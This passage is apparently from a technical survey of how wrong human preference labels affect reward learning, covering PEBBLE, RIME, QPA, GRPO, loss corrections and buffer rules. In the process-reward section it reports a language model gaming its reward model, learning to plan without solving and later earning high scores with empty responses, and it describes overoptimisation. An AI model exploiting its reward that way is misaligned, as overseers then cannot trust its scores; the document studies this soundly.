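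PEBBLE updates on random batches instead of full sweeps, and it calculates the targets with a second, slower copy of the value network, which makes training more stable. Every two steps, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the main network. Because of this delay, reducing an old error tenfold would take roughly 92,000 gradient steps, even if the main network always matched its targets perfectly. If the agent takes one gradient step per time step, it takes only 20,000 between two feedback rounds, so about 60% of the old error would remain when the reward model changes again.

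This estimate is for an error that is the same in every state, which fades the slowest but doesn't affect the agent's choices. Differences in error between behaviours can fade faster, because an agent that moves between overrated and underrated states mixes their errors. But if an overrated gait keeps the robot in the same few states, its error also fades slowly. None of the PEBBLE experiments measure this delay directly.

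### Losing skills at the first feedback round

The reward changes most abruptly when training switches from exploration to learning from feedback. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration phase but resets the Q-function, which then learns from a reward model trained on a single batch of labels.

Cheng and colleagues trained agents without feedback for 20,000 steps on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, then switched to labels with a 30% error rate. Performance dropped sharply at the switch. They attribute this to the new Q-function, which learns from a biased reward and misguides the policy, erasing what the agent gained from exploration.

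Their remedy is to warm-start the reward model. During exploration, the reward network learns to predict the novelty reward. The program first rescales that reward to fit between −1 and 1, the range of the network's output, by subtracting the average and dividing by three standard deviations. When feedback begins, the agent keeps its policy, Q-function and reward network. All three match the same reward, so the agent doesn't have to relearn its value estimates from scratch. In the two walking tasks, the drop was smaller and the agents recovered sooner.

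RIME combines the warm start with a filter that removes or reverses suspicious labels. Cheng and colleagues tested the two parts separately, with five runs each:

| Method | Walker return, 10% wrong | Walker return, 30% wrong | Button-press success, 10% wrong | Button-press success, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
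| Both | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

The warm start alone produced modest gains at best, smaller than the variation between runs. It helped much more when combined with the filter. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, the two parts added 52 and 26 points separately but 310 together. The likely reason, which Cheng and colleagues give, is that the filter uses the reward model's predictions to identify wrong labels, so it works poorly if those predictions are uninformative at the start.

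Noisy rewards clearly can wipe out early skills, but the evidence that this lowers the final result is weaker. The warm start both keeps the old Q-function and gives the reward model a better start, and the experiments don't show which of these reduces the drop.

The warm start may also have a drawback. A network that has learned to reward novelty has to unlearn that later, and Ash and Adams found that image classifiers sometimes learned less well when their training continued from earlier weights. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the benefit evidently outweighed any such drawback.

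### Judging and replaying recent behaviour

QPA is designed to reduce both terms of the average bound. It collects human feedback on the agent's recent behaviour, which should reduce the reward error in the states the agent now visits. It also trains the value network more often on that behaviour, which should reduce the network's own error in those states.

Hu and colleagues developed the first remedy, QPA, after finding that PEBBLE often requested labels for behaviour the agent had abandoned. In three walking and running tasks, the current policy gave a low probability to the actions in the clips that PEBBLE selected. Labels on such clips may improve the reward model overall, but they contribute little to the value estimates relevant to the current policy. In most tasks, QPA draws its clips at random from the last ten episodes. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the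 whole replay buffer instead, performance fell.

The second remedy, hybrid replay, takes half of each training batch from the recent episodes and half from the whole replay buffer. With 200 episodes of equal length in the buffer, the last ten make up 5% of a normal batch but about 52% of a hybrid one. The value network therefore relearns the current behaviour much faster after a change of reward, while still training on older experience. After the last feedback round, QPA returns to normal sampling.

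QPA also cuts each pair of clips into 20 pairs of shorter ones that keep the original label. This gives the reward model more examples, but it copies any wrong label 20 times.

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, the method that adds labels made by the reward model, over five runs. The last column shows SAC trained on the true reward:

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
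|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door-open (success), 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three in all 15 reported combinations of task and label budget, but some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On Quadruped-walk, for example, QPA's standard deviation was about 300.

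When QPA's parts were added one at a time, asking about recent behaviour improved the results, and combining it with hybrid replay was essential to the method's success. Hybrid replay alone helped slightly in some tasks, and cutting up the clips usually helped. The number of recent episodes also matters. Performance on Quadruped-run didn't improve when QPA drew clips from the last 50 episodes, but clips from a very small set of episodes may be too alike to be informative.

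These comparisons all used correct labels, so they show that QPA makes better use of correct feedback but don't show whether it tolerates wrong feedback. Hu and colleagues also tested QPA on Cheetah-run with 100 labels from two people, who may have judged inconsistently, and it again beat PEBBLE.

When some labels are wrong, asking only about recent behaviour helps to correct overrated behaviour, which the agent keeps showing, but makes it even less likely that anyone will see wrongly rejected behaviour again. PEBBLE can still pick an old clip of the rejected behaviour, but QPA can't once ten newer episodes have replaced it. QPA also keeps every old label in the preference buffer, so early mistakes stay in the reward model's training data.

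### Language models with one reward per response

The multiplier of 100 comes from adding up separate errors over many steps. In ordinary RLHF for language models, though, the reward model scores a response only once, at the end. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the traditional set-up and notes that the discount factor is usually 1. Lambert explains that discounting makes little sense here because the reward measures the quality of the whole response, and there is no good reason to count some words less than others.

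The correct value at any point in the response is then the expected final score, minus any remaining penalty for moving away from the starting model. The program calculates that penalty instead of learning it from people. So if the final score is wrong by at most e, the value is wrong by at most e, however long the response is.

The multiplier can return if a reward model scores every step of a response, as process reward models do for mathematical reasoning. If each score can be off by e, the sum of 20 scores can be off by up to 20e. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained such a model on human judgements of individual reasoning steps and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the language model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5%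 before training. The reward model had given high scores to steps that planned a solution, so the language model learned to plan without solving the problem.

They then used the lowest step score instead of the sum. The lowest of any number of scores can be wrong by at most e, so the number of steps no longer affects the maximum error. Training remained stable for over 200 steps, and the best version averaged 49.3%. At step 270, however, the language model began to exploit the reward model with irrelevant or empty responses that received high scores. Using the lowest score also changes which steps get the credit or blame, so the smaller range of values may not be the only reason for the improvement.

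### Value networks as baselines

Language-model training also uses value estimates differently. In PPO, the value network predicts how well a response will turn out, and the algorithm subtracts this prediction from the actual result. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the chosen words more or less likely. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that this makes training robust to an imperfect value network, because subtracting a prediction doesn't change the training objective on average.

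That holds if the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made before the word was written. Many systems also include the value estimates for later words, to reduce random variation. A setting called λ controls how much these later estimates count. At λ = 1 they cancel out, but at the common setting of 0.95 they don't, so their errors affect training.

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems with long written reasoning. A program checked the answers, so the rewards were almost always correct. But they started the value network from a reward model, as is common. That reward model had learned to score only complete responses and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The value network's estimates therefore rose as a response went on, which made the early words look better than they were. Training then favoured short responses,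 and the model lost its ability to reason at length and solved 5.6% of the problems.

Their main remedy resembles RIME's warm start. Before the main training, they trained the value network on responses from the unchanged language model until its predictions matched the actual results. With this step, the model solved 29.4% of the problems. Setting λ to 1 for training the value network, while keeping a lower λ for the language model, raised this to 41.9%. The reward had almost no error, and all of this damage came from the value network's error, the α in the bound.

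Value networks can also fail in less obvious ways. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that they can tell different responses apart but don't track how the value changes within a single response.

### Training without a value network

Many current methods have no value network. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes this as the standard approach for training models to reason, and *Le Critique* (2026) also reports a shift away from value networks. GRPO, one of these methods, generates several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average.

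When each response's advantage is its score minus the average score for the same prompt, errors in the reward model directly affect the advantages. An error that raises all the scores for a prompt equally cancels out. But if the reward model overrates one of eight responses by 1, that response's advantage is 0.875 too high and each of the other seven is 0.125 too low. Because there is no separate value network to carry over errors from earlier training, a corrected reward model takes effect immediately. However, the correction doesn't remove what the language model has already learned from the error.

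GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Random label errors shrink the gaps between rewards, and this division should compensate, because halving all the gaps leaves the result unchanged. But it also enlarges errors when the responses are equally good. If eight responses deserve the same score and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.01, dividing by 0.01 makes their advantages as large as those in a group with large, real differences in quality.

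Researchers are now trying to bring back value networks. *Le Critique* points out that training on large groups of responses has to wait for the slowest one, and it gives the value network information that the language model doesn't have to improve the network's estimates. *Unlocking the Critic* uses a frozen value network as the only reward. Any error in the network's value estimates is therefore also an error in the reward, and further training can't correct it because the network is frozen.

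## How can wrong labels be found and corrected?

A reward model usually learns the general pattern in its labels before it memorises the exceptions, so for a while wrong labels tend to have a higher loss than correct ones. Most methods for finding errors therefore treat high-loss labels as suspect, then drop them, reverse them or reduce their influence. However, a correct label also has a high loss when the reward model is wrong.

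### How RIME sets its threshold

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, needs a cut-off above which a label counts as suspect. They derive it from the loss on correct answers. Suppose that for every pair this loss is at most ρ. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ) and the wrong one at most 1 − e^(−ρ). A label that records the wrong answer then has a loss of at least

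−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 90%, so every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35. Any loss cut-off between 0.1 and 2.35 would separate every wrong label from the correct ones.

The derivation guarantees a clean separation only if the model already favours the correct answer on every pair, because the two limits meet when ρ is ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss on an answer with a probability of 50%. In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the highest loss among the labels it trained on in the previous update. The resulting threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the guarantee no longer holds.

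### Allowing for new behaviour

As the agent improves, people judge behaviour that the reward model hasn't seen before, and correct labels on it can have high losses. RIME therefore adds an allowance to the threshold:

threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β · s

Here s is the standard deviation of the losses. On the walking and running tasks, β falls from 3 to 1 over the first 60 training passes, about a third of all passes on Walker. With ρ at 0.5 and s at 0.4, the threshold falls from 2.14 to 1.34. RIME would at first keep any label that the model gives a probability of at least 12%, and later only those given at least 26%.

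RIME trains on labels with a loss below the threshold. It reverses labels with a loss above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which means the model gives them a probability of less than 0.1%. It leaves the labels in between out of that update. RIME deletes no labels and sorts the whole preference buffer again at each update, so a label left out of one update can return in a later one.

RIME's published algorithm starts with ρ at infinity, so the first threshold is also infinite and RIME drops nothing from the first batch. If early judgements are worse, that batch is the most likely to have poor labels.

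With 30% of labels wrong, RIME's threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on the button-pressing task. These correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%, so on the button-pressing task RIME discarded nearly every label that the model disagreed with.

Reversing a label is riskier than dropping it. If the label was correct, dropping it only loses a correct label, while reversing it also adds a wrong one. The 0.1% limit is strict. With 30% of labels flipped at random, a model that fitted the general pattern in all of them would never give either answer a probability below 30%, so it presumably reaches 0.1% only after the filter has removed most of the labels that contradict it. In tests at that error rate, reversing labels raised the return on Walker from 693 to 741 and success at button-pressing from 51% to 80%, though the Walker gain is small compared with the variation between runs.

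### RIME's results

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. A scripted teacher randomly flipped labels at five error rates up to 30%. The researchers ran every method ten times, and the table shows averages over all five error rates. SURF is the self-labelling method described earlier, and RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where the reward networks disagree.

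| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 | 211 | 584 | 838 |
| Cheetah (return) | 605 | 341 | 424 | 602 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 126 | 153 | 416 |
| Button press (success) | 50% | 43% | 27% | 86% |
| Sweep into hole (success) | 19% | 16% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 11% | 12% | 42% |

RIME clearly led on every task except Cheetah, where it made no difference. SURF and RUNE, which are designed to get more out of each label, did worse than PEBBLE on every task, as we would expect if they also get more out of each wrong label.

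At a 30% error rate, RIME scored 741 to PEBBLE's 431 on Walker and 80% to 22% at button-pressing, over five runs. Both methods had twice as many labels in these runs as in the tests with fewer errors. With the original number of labels, RIME scored 493 to PEBBLE's 230 on Walker and 39% to 18% at button-pressing. Doubling the labels therefore helped both methods on Walker, but at button-pressing it helped RIME, which has a filter, much more than PEBBLE.

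RIME stops working well as the error rate approaches 50%. On Walker with 1,000 labels, the return was 498 with 40% of labels wrong and 164 with 45% wrong. Using 10,000 labels raised these returns only to 555 and 313. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 10,000 labels with 40% errors are equivalent to 400 clean ones, and 1,000 labels with 30% errors are equivalent to only 160, yet the 1,000-label set produced the better agent. A shortage of information can't explain this, so RIME's filter probably makes too many mistakes at such high error rates.

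RIME also did well with B-Pref's short-sighted teacher, whose errors are systematic. On Walker it scored 952, close to its 959 with correct labels, while PEBBLE scored 763. Some of RIME's performance may be due to its warm start rather than its filter.

In the backflip test with five students, the program mixed clips from the RIME and PEBBLE runs in random order, so the students didn't know which method they were teaching. RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE, even though nearly 40% of the labels contradicted the expert-written reward. The test covers only one task and five people, but few other studies in this area use both real human mistakes and a blind comparison.

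### Changing the loss instead of the labels

Another approach keeps every label and changes the loss. If errors are random and their rate η is known, the simplest correction is to put the predicted probability P through the random-error formula before calculating the loss:

(1 − η)·P + η·(1 − P)

The model then no longer has to shrink its score gaps to account for the noise. The adjustment Ibarz and colleagues made for Atari, 0.9P + 0.05, is this formula with η at 5%.

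It's also possible to correct the loss itself. If L(y) is the ordinary loss on the recorded label and L(ȳ) is the loss on the opposite label, the corrected loss is

[(1 − η)·L(y) − η·L(ȳ)] / (1 − 2η)

To check the corrected loss, suppose the true answer is y, so a share 1 − η of labels are y and a share η are ȳ. Averaging the corrected loss over both gives [(1 − η)² − η²]·L(y) / (1 − 2η), which equals L(y), the loss on a clean label.

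The second version is risky with small datasets. In the Bradley-Terry model, L(ȳ) − L(y) equals the score gap g in favour of the recorded label, so the corrected loss is L(y) − η·g / (1 − 2η). At an error rate of 30%, the last term is 0.75g, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With plenty of data, conflicting labels prevent this, but a network that can memorise each label separately can reduce its loss by widening every gap, including those for wrong labels.

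Both corrections need a good estimate of η and assume that all pairs have the same error rate. Robust losses don't need an estimate. One example is mean absolute error (MAE), which is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The losses for the two possible labels add up to 1, so random flips multiply the average loss by 1 − 2η and add a constant, which doesn't change where the minimum is. But MAE favours extreme predictions. If 70% of people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 100%, so the model learns that A is preferred but not how strongly.

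A compromise called t-CE uses the first few terms of a series for the ordinary loss, −ln P = (1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 and so on. One term gives MAE, and infinitely many give the ordinary loss. The next table shows how hard one label pulls on the score gap under each loss:

| Probability the model gives the label | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | t-CE, four terms | MAE | Corrected prediction, η = 30% |
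|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Label smoothing barely reduces the influence of the labels that most strongly contradict the model. The three losses to its right nearly eliminate it, so they are in effect soft filters.

Cheng and colleagues compared several of these methods on data with 30% of labels flipped. ADT is a simple filter that drops the labels with the highest loss, increasing the share dropped from zero to 30%.

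| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| MAE | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| ADT | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

PEBBLE's Quadruped score seems to come from runs with half as many labels as RIME had. With the same number of labels, PEBBLE scored 165, still well below RIME.

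Label smoothing didn't help, as the pulls in the previous table would suggest. ADT did surprisingly well without a warm start. It nearly matched RIME on two tasks, and it beat RIME's filter on Walker and button-pressing when that filter also had no warm start. ADT's limit of 30% happened to equal the true error rate, which a real project wouldn't know. Still, these results give little reason to think RIME's more elaborate threshold is better than dropping a fixed share of labels, if the share is about right.

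### Several models checking each other

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. *TREND* adapts a method called co-teaching, in which models select data for each other. It trains three reward networks with different starting weights and data orders. For each batch, the first network picks the 60% of labels on which its loss is lowest, and the second network trains on them. The second selects for the third, and the third for the first.

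In a robot hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Out of every 100 labels, the networks therefore kept 48 correct and 12 wrong, and dropped 12 correct and 28 wrong. By the rule of thumb, the 60 remaining labels are equivalent to about 22 clean ones, compared with 4 for the original 100. This probably overstates the benefit, because the selection favours labels that the networks already predict well and so learn less from.

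Networks that selected for each other did better on this task than networks that each selected for themselves, and both did better than PEBBLE. On button-pressing at the same error rate, PEBBLE failed completely, while exchanging labels raised success to about 40%. Adding one expert demonstration raised it to about 90%. The agent first learns to imitate the demonstration and keeps practising it during training, so it has guidance that wrong labels can't affect. PEBBLE with a demonstration still did poorly, so the agent needed both the demonstration and the exchange of labels.

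Exchanging labels helps if the networks make different mistakes. All three learn from the same preference buffer, so a systematic error in the labels will probably cause the same mistake in each network.

Wang and colleagues similarly use the ten reward models they trained on HH-RLHF to estimate how strong each preference is. They reverse labels that disagree with the models' scores and smooth the labels on pairs with nearly equal scores. They also require a gap between the two responses' scores that depends on the strength of the preference. They report that these changes make training more stable and produce better language models.

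GPT-4's judgments support treating these two groups differently. GPT-4 also disagreed with most of the labels that the models contradicted most strongly, but it disagreed with only about half of the labels where the scores were nearly equal, so reversing the labels in that second group would not help.

### Comparing labels on similar responses

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, looks for labels that are out of line with those on similar text. It uses single responses marked as good or bad instead of pairs. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The program then calculates the cost of matching the label on one response with the predicted score of another:

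cost = squared distance between the two texts + loss between the label and the prediction

SelectiveRM matches labels to the reward model's scores using optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the matching with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch for a label is small if the reward model gives similar responses a score that fits it. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a set share, ideally equal to the share of labels that are correct, so it can leave out labels that fit poorly. The reward model then trains on the matches.

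In tests with 20% of labels flipped at random, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error of the predicted scores from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on a safety dataset. The best of 15 other methods did slightly worse, with errors of 0.066 and 0.062. Most of SelectiveRM's improvement came from leaving labels unmatched, since the errors were still only 0.065 and 0.062 without the comparison of texts.

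The paper also used the reward models to train language models, and another model scored the safety of the language models' responses to harmful requests. With SelectiveRM, the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

SelectiveRM depends on a good estimate of the error rate, which it gets from a program called Cleanlab. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer but 39% of HH-RLHF, well above the 25% of pairs that Wang and colleagues' models contradicted. The HH-RLHF figure may be high partly because that dataset contains comparisons. Splitting each pair into one "good" and one "bad" response mislabels the loser whenever both responses are good. Using the 39% figure could therefore remove a lot of correct data.

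According to its own paper, SelectiveRM may fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern. If people always favour long answers, similar long answers will have the same wrong label, so none of those labels will look out of place.

### Errors that depend on what the clips show

All the main tests of these methods flip labels at random. Real mistakes probably cluster on pairs that are hard to judge, and Li and colleagues tested whether RIME can cope with that. They created eight kinds of error that depend on the behaviour shown or on the reward model:

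- Distance errors affect the pairs of clips that are most alike, measured either directly or by a trained network.
- Magnitude errors affect pairs in which the robot uses much more force in one clip than in the other.
- Margin errors affect the pairs to which the reward model gives the closest scores.
- Adversarial errors affect the pairs on which a wrong label has the lowest loss, so that RIME is least likely to notice.
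- Three hybrids combine margin errors with distance or magnitude errors.

With 10% of labels wrong, these errors led to a lower average return than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%) on three walking and running tasks. The share was 46% at a 20% error rate, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. On robot-arm tasks, where five kinds of error were tested, the errors did more harm than random flips in all 15 comparisons at the 10% rate.

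The 83% figure is the share of comparisons in which these errors were worse than random flips, however small the difference. Each comparison uses averages of five runs, and some gaps are tiny, such as 642 against 652 on Cheetah. Li and colleagues also tuned the mix in the magnitude hybrid separately for each task and error rate, which may have made the hybrid harder than one with a fixed mix.

Some of the differences are too large to dismiss, however. With 30% of labels wrong on Cheetah, RIME's return was 473 with random flips and 182 with margin errors. With 40% wrong, the returns were 309 and 2. RIME's threshold makes margin errors hard to catch. When two clips have nearly equal scores, the model gives each answer a probability of about 50%, so the loss is about 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong. Both thresholds that RIME settled on in Cheng and colleagues' tests were higher than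 that, so such labels would pass.

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which have no filter. These are the average returns with 30% of labels wrong:

| Task and type of error | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 363 | 535 | 406 | 93 |
| Walker, margin | 498 | 280 | 182 | 195 |
| Cheetah, random | 473 | 466 | 456 | 201 |
| Cheetah, margin | 182 | 322 | 413 | 213 |
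| Quadruped, random | 313 | 130 | 139 | 105 |
| Quadruped, margin | 195 | 146 | 109 | 148 |
| Button press, random | 2,782 | 259 | 234 | 709 |
| Button press, margin | 865 | 518 | 378 | 639 |

They report that RIME was not the best method in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Ranking the methods by the final returns in their tables lowers these shares to 81%, 50% and 28%. By both measures, RIME was the best method least often on Cheetah and most often on Quadruped. SURF was often the worst of the four, probably because it multiplies wrong labels, and RUNE tended to be the most stable.

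The first row is also a problem for RIME, which scored 363 on Walker against PEBBLE's 535 with random flips, the errors RIME is designed for. Cheng and colleagues had reported 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE with the same number of labels. Both studies averaged only a few runs, and scores varied widely between runs, so RIME's advantage on Walker is uncertain. With random flips on Quadruped and button-pressing, RIME scored higher than PEBBLE in both studies.

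Errors that depend on behaviour aren't always worse than random ones. In a task where a cart balances a pole, a small vision-language model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, but the agent still learned, with a return of −201. With random flips at the same rate, the return was −2,237. The model mostly confused images in which the pole was at nearly the same angle, and these mistakes do little harm. A person who errs only when two clips are about equally good may therefore do less damage than you would expect from the error rate. Margin errors, like the swapped close pairs in Wu's test, are more severe because they reverse every label in the chosen group.

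Developers who know what kind of mistakes people make can use that knowledge to choose which labels to remove. Li and colleagues tested a version of RIME that used the error rate and the fact that errors affected similar clips. It removed that share of labels, starting with the most similar pairs, and consistently beat ordinary RIME on Walker. Few projects would have this information, but they could let people skip pairs that look alike, which would prevent many of these errors.

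### Can a filter lock in an early mistake?

All the filters described here rely at least partly on a model trained on the labels they check. If the model learned something false from early labels, the filter could reject later labels that would correct the error.

In the earlier example of a systematic error, 90% of the first 200 labels wrongly favour A over B, so the reward model gives B a probability of about 10%. Without a filter, 267 later labels are enough to raise B to 50%. With the threshold RIME settled on for Walker, it keeps a label only if the model gives that label a probability of at least 38%. RIME would therefore leave out every later label that favours B, and collecting more labels on this pair would not help. It would also leave out the few early labels for B that had limited the gap. The gap could then grow until the model gives B less than 0.1%, at which point RIME would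 start flipping correct labels to favour A.

This is an inference from RIME's rules, because none of these studies puts wrong labels in the early rounds and then tracks what happens to correct ones. RIME also has some protection against it. Many surprising labels together increase the standard deviation of the losses, which raises the threshold, and the allowance is larger in early rounds. Labels on other behaviour can also change the model's prediction for this pair, and RIME would then accept the labels it had rejected, because it keeps them.

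Some experiments suggest that a filter can be too strict. Cheng and colleagues replaced RIME's moving threshold with fixed ones. A threshold of 0.5 accepts only labels with a probability of at least 61%, so where the model is undecided, it rejects both answers and can't learn from either. On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, this filter scored 98, while PEBBLE scored 431 with no filter. A looser threshold of 1.1 scored 468. The danger varies by task, since even the worst fixed threshold beat PEBBLE at button-pressing.

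In a closer test, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (*Preference VLM*, 2025) applied RIME's filter to labels from a vision-language model and found no significant improvement. They suggest that the reward model first learned from unreliable labels, and that filtering by its predictions then amplified the errors. They show only the agent's success rate, which doesn't directly measure whether this happened. The labels were also unreliable throughout training, not only at the start.

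One remedy is to be more lenient with new labels, though this can go too far. Cheng and colleagues tried setting the allowance by how much the reward networks disagree about a pair, which tends to be greatest for new behaviour. On Walker, this did worse than setting it by the standard deviation of the losses, possibly because it often accepted too many new labels, right or wrong.

### Trusted labels and fresh review

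Checking the filter requires information that doesn't come from the reward model. One source is a trusted check set, a small group of pairs that people label with extra care and that is kept out of filtering. If the reward model becomes less accurate on these pairs after filtering, the filter is doing harm. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the check set can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

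A more direct check is to have people relabel a random sample of what the filter rejected. The filter will always reject some correct labels. In the hammering test, about 30% of the labels that the networks dropped were correct, and the filter still helped. If most of the rejected labels are correct, the filter is doing the opposite of what it should. The sample should cover each feedback round separately, because a good average could hide the loss of correct labels from the latest rounds.

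Neither check works if the reviewers share the original bias. Someone who still overlooks B's fault-free gait will confirm the old labels. Reviewers therefore need something the first labeller lacked, such as longer clips or examples of how well the agent can eventually perform. In control tasks, showing people their first-round pairs again later in training would take little time, since the students in the backflip test spent only about five minutes labelling.

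Ghosh and colleagues' full method includes fresh human review. A vision-language model labels most pairs, and RIME's rules sort those labels. Labels between the two thresholds are treated as uncertain, and people review a random selection of them, up to 5% of each batch. The human labels skip the filter and go straight into training, and they also help improve the vision-language model. On five robot-arm tasks, the method matched or beat PEBBLE with half as many human labels. Choosing pairs for human review at random from all the agent's experience worked less well.

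In the example of A and B, a label for B with a probability of 10% would fall between the thresholds, so a person might see it and correct the mistake. If the probability were below 0.1%, the method would reverse the label without human review. Reviewers should also check a sample of the reversed labels, because the model is most confident about these and a mistake here does the most damage.

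## Should old judgements be kept, down-weighted or discarded?

A simpler option than filtering labels one by one is to train only on recent labels or give older ones less weight. Whether this helps depends on how the old labels differ from the new ones. If the old labels only contain more random errors, discarding them can hurt more than it helps, because they still contain useful information. Keeping them can do much more harm if their errors favour the wrong answer.

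### Comparing the rules on one buffer

Take the earlier example, in which people get 40% of the first 500 labels wrong and 10% of the next 1,000, all at random. To compare buffer rules, we can work out how many error-free labels would be equally informative:

effective labels = [Σ w · (1 − 2η)]² / Σ w²

Here w is a label's weight, η is its error rate, and the sums run over all the labels. The numerator is the square of the total signal, and the denominator is the chance variation. The formula suits weak preferences, where even error-free labels split close to 50–50, so all labels vary by about the same amount. It also assumes that all the labels concern the same kind of comparison. With equal weights and a single error rate, it becomes the rule of thumb used so far.

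If the buffer keeps everything, the signal is 500 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.8 = 900, and 900² / 1,500 = 540. The same calculation for other rules, with 100 labels per round, gives:

| Rule | Effective labels |
|---|---|
| Use only the last 500 labels | 320 |
| Cut a label's weight by 20% each round | 478 |
| Keep everything at full weight | 540 |
| Cut a label's weight by 10% each round | 599 |
| Drop exactly the first 500 labels | 640 |
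| Weight each label by 1 − 2η | 660 |

The short window does worst because it drops 500 good labels along with the 500 bad ones. Dropping the bad ones gains 100 effective labels, but dropping the good ones as well loses 320. Any window shorter than about 840 labels does worse here than keeping everything. The 20% discount has the same problem to a lesser degree, because by round 15, labels from round 6, the first good round, count for only 13% as much as the newest ones.

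The best weighting gives each early label a quarter of the weight of a later one. This adds only 20 effective labels compared with dropping the early ones, so a project that knows which rounds were bad loses little by deleting those labels. However, in this example, keeping early labels at full weight is better than dropping them if their error rate is below about 32%, even if they are less accurate than later ones.

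A constant discount also limits how much a buffer can be worth. If each round multiplies older labels' weights by γ, the buffer is never worth more than (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) rounds of labels. For a 20% cut per round, the limit is nine rounds, or 900 labels, which are equivalent to 576 error-free labels at a 10% error rate. A buffer that keeps every label at full weight has no such limit, and after 30 rounds it would be worth 1,470 error-free labels.

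These figures assume that the reward model trains equally on labels of equal weight. PEBBLE trains more on old labels than on new ones, so a mild discount on the old labels might only offset that imbalance.

### When old labels favour the wrong answer

Now suppose the first 500 labels are wrong 90% of the time because the person hadn't noticed a fault in one kind of behaviour. Each early label then has a signal of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and cancels a good one. The last column of the next table is for comparisons with a 10% error rate throughout:

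| Rule | First 500 labels 90% wrong | All labels 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 107 | 960 |
| Use only the last 500 | 320 | 320 |
| Cut weights by 20% each round | 388 | 537 |
| Drop exactly the first 500 | 640 | 640 |

Discarding old labels is now clearly better for the affected comparisons. After round ten, the buffer holds 500 labels of each kind, so keeping them all provides no net signal on these comparisons because the two halves cancel out.

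Drift produces the same numbers even when nobody makes more mistakes than usual. If a person's standard reverses, their old labels go from 90% right to 90% wrong. But a person's standard will rarely reverse on everything. Someone who stops rewarding a robot for wandering probably still dislikes it falling over. The first column then applies to wandering and the second to falling, so any rule that depends only on a label's age will handle one of them badly.

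### Keeping everything in iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of buffer rules for language models, using four rounds of iterated RLHF. Each round added comparisons of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. Labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, replaced human judgements of which response was better. The models in training were much smaller, with 410 million parameters for the Pythia language model and 70 million, or 160 million in some tests, for the reward models.

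Researchers use a gold model to measure true quality cheaply. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the reward model, to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a network to capture fully. In a typical run, the gold score rises for a while and then often falls even as the trained reward model's score keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

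Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

- all the comparisons collected so far, which came to 4,000 by the fourth round
- only the latest 1,000
- a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round

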